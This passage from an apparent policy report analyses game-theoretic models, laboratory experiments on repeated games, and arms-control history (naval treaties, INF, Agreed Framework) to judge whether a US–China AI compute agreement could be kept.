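In this example the laggard never drops out, however far behind it falls, because old discoveries are still useful to it. Rediscovering something the leader already has brings the laggard 0.45 per period forever, which is worth 8.55 today. A period of research therefore brings 3.42 on average and costs 1.25, including the accidents.

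If a leader that is far ahead breaks the deal, the laggard learns at the same average speed through its own research but stays about one discovery further behind until the race ends. This extra lead is worth 0.45 per period to the leader, while the laggard's accidents reduce the leader's payoff by only 0.25. The table shows how the outcome at a very large gap changes with α if the other numbers stay the same.

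| Value of an ordinary discovery (α) | What happens when the gap is very large |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | The laggard drops out without a deal |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | The laggard would race, but the leader shares to prevent its accidents |
| Above 0.5 | Both race, so a deal needs a smaller gap and may be impossible at any gap |

Higher stakes can make the deal easier. If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share, whatever the size of the gap.

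Paying the laggard not to race often works less well than sharing technology with it. A laggard that takes money learns nothing, so it falls further behind each year and the leader has less reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees the last payment and would start racing before it, the leader foresees that, and the deal unravels. A lump sum fails because the laggard can take it and race. Shared technology keeps the laggard strong enough to punish a leader that stops sharing. In some cases only money works, but the result is a reason for caution about the side-payments considered earlier for a compute cap.

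Stafford and Trager also study two kinds of secrecy. If the laggard can do research in secret, the deal can still hold without inspections, provided that transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or very harmful. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to hand one over at fixed intervals. But after a run of bad luck, the leader may have none left to hand over. The laggard cannot tell whether this is bad luck or cheating, so the deal ends. As in Yared's model, a deal can break down although nobody has cheated, but here the leader is the one that cannot deliver.

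The model for this trade, in which a laggard gets shared AI in return for not racing, is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, and the final text also promised them civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge evidence that states that receive such help are more likely to seek weapons. Shared AI could likewise help a laggard that later decides to race.

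The deal also lets the leader continue until it reaches transformative AI, rather than capping both sides. The model treats transformative AI as a prize with no danger of its own. If Chinese developers already learn most of what they need from American AI models, as Gan's baseline assumes, the United States has less to sell. It could offer remote access to its models, but this, like money, would not make China any better able to resume the race if the United States cut off access.

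### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race riskier

Accidents happen at a fixed rate in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let each state choose how careful to be. Two states race once. Each has a capability x, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. The first state wins with probability

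1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁−k₂))).

The winner's technology works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1−η, where η measures how much each state minds losing to the other. If it fails, there is a disaster and both states get 0.

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 6, a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by accepting another ten percentage points of disaster risk. The equations imply that two equal states that know they are equal both choose

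s = 2/(mη),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With η = 0.9, they take no risk at m = 2, but the risk of disaster is 63% at m = 6 and 78% at m = 10.

A large capability gap makes the race safer. If η is 0.9 and even the smallest advantage decides the race, a leader whose capability is 0.45 higher runs a 50% risk, and one that is 0.9 ahead runs none. Learning the rival's strength can therefore make states compete less if they discover they are far apart, or cut corners if they discover they are close.

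Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. The first case is always at least as safe as the second. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on m. In their example, it is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. They expect m to be low early in a technology's development, when luck matters a great deal, and high near the end.

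Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented much of this buildup.

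Inspections under a compute agreement would also reveal something about each country's strength, which helps both sides enforce the deal while it holds. If the deal collapses late in the race, when the countries are close, the same knowledge could make them more reckless. This is an inference from Emery-Xu and colleagues' result, since they do not model agreements, but it is a reason to prefer inspections that confirm compliance without revealing how good each side's models are.

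### Would a likely winner sign?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has computed or block forbidden computations. To see whether an agreement based on such chips would last, they use a simple game between two blocs. Each bloc either complies or secretly cheats, and once one detects cheating, both race. There is no private information about payoffs. Complying is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If P is the chance that the first to cheat wins and p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, a bloc complies when

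W × (1−p) × P < 1.

With W = 1.5 and p = 10%, the agreement holds if P is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie expect fast detection to keep P closer to 50%.

The same condition shows whether a state would sign a treaty in the first place, if P now means its chance of winning without one. The state signs if the risk of catastrophe is above the threshold in the table.

| Value of winning (W) | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance of winning | Certain to win |
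|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Any | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | Any | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 67% |

Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still sign. With W = 1.5, it would do so only if it put the risk above 17%. At their own illustrative figure of 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to it and it refuses, although a small concession from the weaker side would change its mind. (The last column is 1−1/W. Aarne and Petrie print 1/W, which does not follow from their inequality.)

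They base the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They reason that the risk would be higher if states failed to coordinate. W is more of a guess. It would be near 1 for a government that mainly wants to keep what it has, and between 2 and 10 for one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size.

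The assumption that most favors an agreement is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the state with an 80% chance of winning signs only when the risk of catastrophe is above 23%.

The design of the chips matters too. If they only report what they compute, a cheater gains little before the other side responds, but both sides have large stocks of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. If the chips block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a state that gets around the block could gain a large lead while its rival's chips are still restricted.

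Both sides in this game share the same estimate of p, but real governments may not. A government that privately thinks the risk is low could claim to fear it greatly, sign the agreement, and then cheat when it saw a chance. Inspectors cannot observe this belief or the cost of conceding.

### Sabotage

A state that fears losing can also try to slow its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games that include this option. In the one-round version, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does.

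A made-up example shows how two countries can both choose sabotage and end up worse off. Suppose each country's growth is worth 3. Sabotage takes 0.5 from the saboteur and 2 from the victim, but gives the saboteur a relative advantage worth 1. Each country then gains 0.5 by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same, so both do it and get 1.5 instead of 3. The result depends on how much governments care about being ahead. If the relative advantage were worth less than 0.5, neither would sabotage the other.

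Root then adds other features one at a time. Weapons that AI breakthroughs might make possible and the chance to strike first both increase the pressure to compete. Repetition also increases it, which is surprising because repetition made restraint possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a breakthrough or a first strike might end the contest, the victim may never get to retaliate, and repetition may just give each state more occasions to worry about being too late.

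Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes catastrophic risks that both countries share and that build up over time. In the example, suppose a year of sabotage permanently raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose its whole future, perhaps because developers under attack rush their work. With δ = 0.9, an increase of about 0.2 percentage points makes sabotage a mistake even if nobody retaliates, but with δ = 0.5 the increase must be more than 8 points.

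Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage can create stability, because a state may not try to dominate through AI if it expects rivals to disable its projects. A RAND researcher's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that this threat is not credible, because neither the US nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

Sabotage could serve as the penalty for breaking a compute agreement, and MIRI's draft treaty allows it as a last resort. But the threat of sabotage deters violations only if a state can avoid it by complying. In Root's one-round game, sabotage benefits a state whatever its rival does, so the threat would give the rival no reason to comply.

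### Is restraint in each side's own interest?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further than Root by arguing that the danger removes the temptation to race. They start from the assumptions of those who advocate an American race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. On these assumptions, a project to build superintelligence might provoke a rival to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat every other great power would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow democracy at home.

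If these dangers are large enough, each state prefers joint restraint even to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q should do the same if

10q > 2q + (1−q),

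or if q is above 11%. Verification could therefore be far from perfect. But the low threshold comes from the 10. If joint restraint is worth only 3, q must exceed 50%, and if it is worth less than 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates the risk of catastrophe above which a state prefers joint restraint to racing alone. This threshold is 1/(1+b) if catastrophe is b times as bad as winning is good, compared with nobody building superintelligence. It is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad. Aarne and Petrie's threshold of 1−1/W is the same, since their W is 1 + 1/b. Their choice of W = 1.5 makes catastrophe only twice as bad as winning is good, so in their model a state certain to win would hold back only if the risk were above 33%.

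A state that fears losing control of its own system may still build it if it doesn't trust its rival to hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. Inspections would have to lower that second estimate below 10% before it preferred to wait.

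In these games, each state chooses between full restraint and an all-out race, but a state under a compute cap could also exceed it slightly. A training run 10% over the limit might add almost no danger and still give a useful advantage. If both sides keep reasoning this way, they may end up in the race they both wanted to avoid.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, this can happen because states choose their level of safety freely. With two equal states, η = 0.9 and m = 10, each state gets 0.55 if both choose full safety. A state that lowers its safety by one percentage point gets about 0.57, because the better chance of winning outweighs the small risk. The other state has the same incentive, and in equilibrium both choose a safety level of 22% and each gets only 0.12. Disaster is the worst outcome for both, but fear of it keeps them at full safety only if m is below about 2.2.

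The comparison is not entirely fair to Katzke and Futerman, because these two states cannot leave the technology unbuilt. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence requires a distinct, visible project that governments can ban outright, and weaker for a gradual limit on computing power. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real violations vary in size and that a state with a commanding lead could use part of it to improve safety, which would make cheating attractive again. They doubt that either point would overturn their main findings. But because violations vary in size, a compute cap needs penalties for small ones, even if both governments sincerely fear a race.

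### Showing that a lead will not be abused

In several of these models, the weaker state's fear of what a winner would do to it drives the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could reassure its rivals. In Stafford and Trager's example, if a promise of restraint cut the laggard's loss from 4 to 1 and left the leader's at 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap. The leader would still want it when only one or two discoveries ahead, so the deal would also work at a gap of one.

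A promise alone does not show that a state is restrained, because promising costs nothing and an aggressive state would do it too. One remedy is a costly signal, which a state would find worth sending only if it meant what it said. A large up-front cost does not work as such a signal here. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 2 to any leader, and an aggressive leader could later gain another 5 by using its dominance. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 2 to be believed, but an aggressive one would accept up to 7, so it can match any signal the restrained leader sends. Costs spread over later years fail for the same reason if the leader must bear them whatever it does.

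A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise is more likely to work, though in this example it would have to exceed 5. The usual penalty is damage to the country's reputation, but a state that dominates all others might no longer need a good one. The United States could instead place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it abused its lead. This would not depend on angry voters or allies, but the assets would have to be worth more to it than world dominance, and AI-driven growth might make a sum that is large today seem small.

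The signal could also become unreliable if the government changed or if power made a sincere government more ambitious. Regular diplomacy can provide fresh evidence about a government's aims but cannot establish what that government would do after winning.

The other remedy is to remove the option of abusing a lead, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to design them for anyone. Developers cannot currently make such refusals reliable. Harmless-looking research could still lead to dangerous weapons, and a limited system might help build a successor without the same limits. The rival would also have to be confident that no secret system existed, which might require tracking large amounts of American compute. This kind of reassurance therefore needs much of the same monitoring as a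 compute cap.

The United States may not need to reassure its rivals completely. They may doubt that AI can bring decisive dominance, that the United States will get there first, or that it would use such power to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up later. If so, several imperfect measures together could lower their fear enough to avert a preventive attack, even if none would satisfy a rival that was certain it would be destroyed.

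The table compares the models and arguments by the four factors that matter most for a compute agreement.

| Source | Patience | Cost of conceding | Breakdown loss | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | Makes a distant laggard less likely to drop out | The laggard gives up its chance of winning, which is larger when the gap is small | The leader shares only if it has enough to fear from a race | Useful, but some deals survive without it |
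| Emery-Xu and colleagues | No role, since there is one round | Safety costs a state some of its chance of winning | Largest between close rivals in a decisive race | Revealing capabilities helps early and may harm late |
| Aarne and Petrie | No direct role | The likely winner gives up most | A higher risk of catastrophe makes the treaty more stable | Fast detection keeps a cheater's odds near 50% |
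| Root | Repetition makes competition worse | Each side gives up the gains from sabotage | Shared risks that build up can support cooperation | Not among the features added to the basic game |
| Katzke and Futerman | No direct role | Small, because winning is itself dangerous | Very large, which is why states prefer restraint | Can be imperfect if restraint is worth much more than racing |
| *Demonstrating Restraint* | Lets an aggressive state pose as a restrained one until it is strong enough | The leader gives up the option of abusing its lead | Preventive war | Must rule out secret systems if the leader forecloses options |

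## Laboratory experiments on patience, hidden information and commitment

Laboratory experiments control patience by setting how long a game is expected to last. Two subjects play for money, and after every round a computer ends the game with a fixed probability that both know. The probability that the game continues serves as the discount factor δ.

### When power is about to shift

In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), Quek used laboratory experiments to separate two explanations of why states fight when both would do better to settle. The first is private information. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

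This does not show that hidden information is harmless when power is stable. Power is stable in Yared's model, but cutting compute can shift it. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same two explanations to a race for superintelligence. It also argues, without experimental evidence, that the commitment problem is the greater danger.

A longer horizon should make this problem worse, and Tingley (2011) tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future*. In every round, two players divide a prize worth 1. Player A proposes a split, and player B accepts it or fights. A fight costs each player 0.2 and gives the winner the whole prize for the rest of the game. B has a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first round but only a 30% chance after that. Both players know all these numbers.

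Suppose the game continues with probability 0.7. If B fights at once, it can expect 0.7/0.3 − 0.2, or 2.13. The most generous offer gives B 1 in the first round, but A then has the advantage and will offer only 0.24 per round, so accepting even that offer is worth 1.56. B should therefore reject every offer. If the game continues with probability 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.8, and B should accept any offer of at least 0.73. B's best choice changes at a continuation probability of 0.5.

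Tingley assigned 36 students to each horizon. They played in groups of 12, where each student faced the other 11 once and then repeated the series. The table shows how often B rejected the first offer.

| Offers | Short horizon (0.3) | Long horizon (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| All, first series | 55% | 54% |
| All, second series | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.7, first series | 24% | 43% |
| At least 0.7, second series | 35% | 61% |

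The effect is large and statistically significant for generous offers. For all offers together, it appears only in the second series, where the evidence is weak (p = 0.08). The students' behavior was also far from the theory's prediction that B rejects every offer under the long horizon and accepts offers of 0.73 or more under the short one. Part of the conflict under the short horizon came from player A, whose average offer in the second series was 0.63, below the 0.73 that B should accept in theory.

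Patience therefore has another drawback besides the long stalemates Fearon predicts. Tingley's players could not hold out for better terms, so the experiment does not test that prediction. A patient government that expects to fall behind has more reason to act early. That government could be the United States if it expects Chinese chips to catch up, or China if it expects American AI to pull further ahead. A deal that kept their relative strength steady would remove part of that reason.

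To test impatience itself rather than the risk that the game will end, Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) made subjects wait for their money. Each round of disagreement delayed payment by a week or a month. The experiment assigned different delays at random, and subjects who lost less by waiting had more bargaining power. A government that can show it loses little by waiting might likewise get better terms.

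People sometimes keep to agreements that no court enforces. In an experiment by Sheremeta and coauthors, groups could settle a conflict through a non-binding procedure, and they often accepted the result. Groups that had paid to use the procedure did so more reliably. But charging for entry led to more conflict than offering the procedure free or imposing it. A costly inspection system might similarly make its members more reliable while discouraging states from joining.

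### How much cooperation a long horizon produces

In theory, a long horizon makes cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how often people then choose it. They had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 points, and the cooperator got 12. If both defected, each got 25. The payoff to each player from joint cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the probability of another round after each one was 0.5 or 0.75.

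The formula (T−C)/(T−R) gives the minimum δ for each payoff. The table compares this minimum with how often the students cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Payoff from joint cooperation | Minimum δ | Cooperation when δ = 0.5 | Cooperation when δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

Only the first of these six conditions fails to meet the minimum. In that condition, cooperation fell from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to about 6% a hundred rounds later. Two others meet the minimum, but cooperation was still low: 26% with a payoff of 32 and a δ of 0.75, and 19% with a payoff of 40 and a δ of 0.5. In these two conditions combined, cooperation also fell as the students gained experience.

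The pattern extends well beyond one university. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices, and estimates how cooperation would change with the horizon under one set of payoffs.

| Experience | Cooperation when δ is about 0.1 | Cooperation when δ is about 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
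| First game | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 81% |

How long a game is likely to last hardly affects how people play their first one. They learn to respond to its expected length only after playing several games with different partners, an opportunity the American and Chinese governments will not have.

Cooperation can be possible and still fail because each player fears being the only one to cooperate. The minimum δ ignores this fear, since the worst payoff, S, does not appear in the formula. Dal Bó and Fréchette also use a stricter test. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that the other will always defect or will cooperate until someone defects. Cooperating is then the better choice if

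δ ≥ (T−C+R−S)/(T−S).

With the earlier payoffs of C=3, T=5 and R=1, the original minimum continuation probability is 0.5 whatever S is. The stricter minimum is 0.67 if S is −1 and 0.9 if S is −15. One of the pooled experiments had payoffs in the same proportions as the S = −15 case and a continuation probability of 0.75, well above the original minimum but below the stricter one. Its 20 subjects cooperated very little. Across the pooled experiments, 56% of subjects cooperated at the start of the seventh game when the stricter condition held, and 16% when it did not.

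For compute, S is the payoff to a state that holds back while its rival races. If both governments believe that a breakout would be decisive, S could be so low that even very patient governments would not risk holding back. Fast detection would then help by limiting both what a cheater can gain and how far behind its victim can fall.

Announcing the final round can also weaken cooperation. In a 2005 experiment by Dal Bó, subjects cooperated less when they knew exactly how long the game would last than when a random draw ended it after the same number of rounds on average. A later experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no such difference in average contributions, but they fell more steeply at the end when subjects knew which round was last. A five-year compute deal might therefore be hard to keep in its last year unless the two governments renewed it well before then.

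### Forgiving a failure that may be an accident

In these experiments, a player who saw a defection knew that the other player had chosen it. Governments under a compute cap will often be less sure that a breach was deliberate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, created the same doubt by sometimes reversing a player's move. The player knew when this had happened, but the partner saw only the final move and could not tell whether it was intended.

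The experiment had 384 subjects at a Harvard laboratory. Each game continued with probability 7/8 after every round, and the subjects changed partners between games. A player who cooperated paid a cost, and the partner gained 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that amount. The next table shows results for the most favourable ratio, 4, from the last four games of each session, when the subjects had some experience.

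| Chance that a move is reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Errors made people more patient with their partners. Many subjects wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error and punished only after a second or third. This patience was enough to keep cooperation as high as it was without errors when the error rate was 1 in 16, but not when it was 1 in 8. Even at the higher rate, most subjects did not punish the first defection.

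Waiting is worthwhile because it makes cooperation last longer when moves can go wrong by accident. Suppose both players always mean to cooperate, but each move has a 1/8 chance of being reversed. At least one move then goes wrong in about 23% of rounds. If the players end cooperation permanently after the first bad round, it lasts about 4 rounds on average. If they wait for two bad rounds in a row, it lasts about 22, and if they wait for three, about 100.

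Waiting also makes sense because most partners were honest. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 23% of subjects always defected when the ratio was 4 and the error rate was 1 in 8. If everyone else always meant to cooperate, a defection in the first round had a 32% chance of being an accident, while a defection after two rounds of cooperation had a 96% chance. A government could likewise treat a missed target much more leniently after years of compliance than in the first year of a deal.

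Leniency was worthwhile only when cooperation was valuable enough. The table shows the expected payoff in points of four strategies against the mix of strategies subjects used, with an error rate of 1 in 8.

| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 2 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 21.0 |
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 3.0 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
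| Stop cooperating for good after two bad rounds in a row | 2.4 | 9.0 | 27.9 |
| Punish once after each two defections in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 29.7 |

At a ratio of 1.5, cooperation in theory cannot last, and the most forgiving of the four strategies earned the least. At a ratio of 2, overlooking one bad round was profitable, but forgiving after a real breakdown was not. At a ratio of 4, both were profitable. For a compute agreement, a high ratio would mean that joint restraint brings a large gain compared with what each side gives up. Two governments that barely prefer the deal to a race cannot safely be as forgiving as two that fear the race greatly.

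In theory, a player who knows that the other is using the most forgiving strategy, which punishes only two defections in a row, can defect in every second round and never be punished. If everyone were this lenient, cheating would be profitable, but hardly anyone in the experiment tried it. At the ratio of 4, a player who defected in the first round and then played the forgiving strategy would have earned about 0.2% more than the best strategy in use, a gain too small for most people to notice. At a ratio of 2, the best exploitative strategy would have earned about 5% more. The subjects did not find that one either, though a government with professional analysts probably would.

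One lenient strategy is self-enforcing at the ratio of 4. If both players cooperate until there are two bad rounds in a row and then defect forever, neither gains by deviating, as long as the error rate is between 3.3% and 27.8%. Without errors the strategy fails, because the first defection goes unpunished and each player would take advantage of that. With errors, a deliberate defection leaves the players one accident away from permanent breakdown, and this risk deters them from exploiting each other's leniency.

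Yared's model is stricter because it requires some penalty for a state each time it misses a concession. The subjects could not ask for a larger contribution in the next round, so they had to either forgive a failure or stop cooperating for at least a round. A compute agreement could impose a small penalty for the first missed concession, which would be milder than a breakdown and harder to exploit than complete forgiveness.

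The errors in the experiment were also independent of each other, so a partner who meant to cooperate was unlikely to defect twice in a row. If a crisis lasts for years, an honest partner may miss two targets in a row. A second miss is then weak evidence of dishonesty, and waiting for one before responding prolongs the peace much less.

The subjects who always defected show how hard it can be to correct mistaken distrust. At the ratio of 4 they earned less than almost anyone else, but many of them never tried cooperating for long enough to learn that it earned more. Meeting a cooperative partner did not make the most persistent defectors more likely to cooperate in the next game. Because moves were sometimes reversed, they could dismiss a cooperative move as an accident. A government convinced that its rival will cheat might dismiss good inspection results in the same way.

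Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016. Theirs is the only attempt listed in FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

### From students to governments

Tingley's students earned $17 on average with the short horizon and $24 with the long one, and the Harvard subjects averaged $22. Small sums can test whether people respond to incentives as the theories predict, because the theories depend on the relative, not absolute, size of payoffs. But small sums cannot reproduce the fear of an irreversible loss. A subject who trusted the wrong partner lost a few points and soon met someone new, whereas a state on the losing side of a decisive breakout might have no chance to recover. That risk probably makes governments less willing than students to overlook a first violation.

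Students might also forgive out of personal kindness, which would be a poor guide to relations between rival states. To test this, Fudenberg and colleagues had each subject divide money with a stranger at the end of the session. Those who gave more were no more likely to overlook a first defection. Leniency therefore seems to have been mainly strategic, which makes it more plausible that governments would behave similarly.

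Lack of experience is a more serious problem. The two governments would be playing a large game for the first time, and beginners in the laboratory respond weakly to the horizon. Officials have advisers who know the theory, but it is unclear how far that makes up for inexperience. Tingley ran the long-horizon game with a university class, testing some students before a lecture on repeated games and others after it. Students who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject the first offer, as the theory predicts, but the margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

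Tingley thinks officials or military officers might reach the predicted behaviour sooner, because they have more experience of shifting power. They might also start preventive wars more often than the students, who were mostly liberal, because conservatives tend to support such wars more. Neither difference is a reason to think that a longer horizon would have the opposite effect on them.

Subjects in all three main designs, Tingley's and those on the prisoner's dilemma with and without errors, also knew things that governments do not: both sides' payoffs, the chance that the game would continue and, where there were errors, how often they occurred. A partner's intention could be hidden, but the cost of cooperating never was. These experiments therefore support parts of Yared's theory, such as the value of a long horizon and the danger of ending a deal after one failure, but they do not test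 whether escalating demands would make a state admit that its costs are low enough to comply.

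## How agreements between rival states have held or failed

An inspector who checks whether a rival is keeping a deal may also learn how to attack that rival, a problem the laboratory games left out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Gan's model of an AI pause omits the risk and counts the inspectors' budget, which Coe and Vaynman treat as negligible.

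### When inspection makes a state vulnerable

In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. The same steps repeat in every period:

1. The monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers the other a share of whatever they dispute.
2. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
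3. If it accepts, it decides whether to start a secret arms programme, which costs money and may fail.
4. The monitoring state may find proof of the programme. Its chances are better if the other state has admitted inspectors.

A made-up example shows how the model works. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the disputed issue is worth 1 per period, or 10 in total. An arms race would leave the monitoring state with 5 and the other with 3, and waste the remaining 2. Under a deal, the state that might arm can get at most 5, because the monitoring state won't accept less than its own 5. A secret programme costs 0.2 and has a 20% chance of success, which would raise that state's 5 to 8. If the programme fails and the monitoring state detects it, which happens with probability τ, the 5 falls to 3. The state keeps the deal if

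0.9 × (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × τ × 2) ≤ 0.2,

or if τ is at least 24%. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

Suppose spies and satellites alone would detect 10% of programmes, so the deal needs inspectors. Inspectors would make detection more likely, but they would also learn where the inspected state is weak, which would give the monitoring state an advantage over it in a race.

| What the monitoring state gains in a race from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest safe level of detection |
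|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 34% |

The level of detection needed rises down the table because the more a monitoring state could win by racing, the less a deal leaves for the other state. If detection exceeds the highest safe level, the inspected state would rather shut the inspectors out and arm openly than risk an attack while it is exposed. In the last row, the inspections that would satisfy one state are too dangerous for the other, so no deal is possible.

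In the first row, a deal is possible however tempting it is to cheat. Even if one state could quickly build a decisive weapon and its rival could respond only slowly, perfect monitoring would leave the rival no worse off than without a deal. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that their main results also hold when both states can arm. Besides monitoring, an AI pause would probably need a way for each country to restart research quickly, because a country that has paused is further behind when it discovers a rival's breakout than if it had never stopped.

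The theory predicts that states will limit weapons they can watch from outside, or weapons that inspectors can check without learning much else. Coe and Vaynman test this with official documents and histories from three settings, which together account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races they studied, not how much of the spending fear of inspectors caused. They chose the settings for variety, so it's hard to say how typical the settings are.

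The first case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites where inspectors could have learned about his security as well as about weapons. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but a state hiding only its leader's whereabouts would have behaved the same way.

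Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so limits on air forces needed inspectors. Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that such inspections could work. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have concluded that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless.

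During the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, before satellite surveillance was good enough to support the 1972 agreements. Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting them anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed putting a sensor at the gate of one missile factory. The sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the others.

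Large data centres, like battleships, are slow to build and hard to hide. But as with interwar aircraft, banned and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because a banned training run looks much like ordinary commercial work from outside. Tamper-resistant chips that report only whether a computation is allowed would serve the same purpose as the factory sensor. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have removed the need to tell tractor factories from tank factories. A cap on the total number of chips works the same way, and it also restricts civilian uses.

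### Four agreements

Coe and Vaynman mainly explain why states sign or refuse to sign agreements. Four agreements show what can happen after states sign. In the first two, a state openly withdrew or secretly broke the terms. In the last two, one side failed to deliver what it had promised, and the other had to work out why.

| Agreement | Who conceded | What was hidden | How the other side read the failure | Did restraint resume? |
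|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaties, from 1922 | Japan accepted a smaller fleet; the United States and Britain gave up ships and Pacific fortifications | The smallest fleet Japan would accept | As a deliberate exit | No |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both destroyed missiles, the Soviet Union more of them | A new Russian missile | As cheating | No |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korea froze its reactors; the United States promised oil and new reactors | Whether Washington could deliver; North Korean uranium work | Each side suspected bad faith | Briefly, from 2007 |
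| Phase One, 2020 | China promised to buy more; the United States cut some tariffs | Whether China could have bought more | With no penalty at first, and an investigation five years later | A new purchase deal in 2025 |

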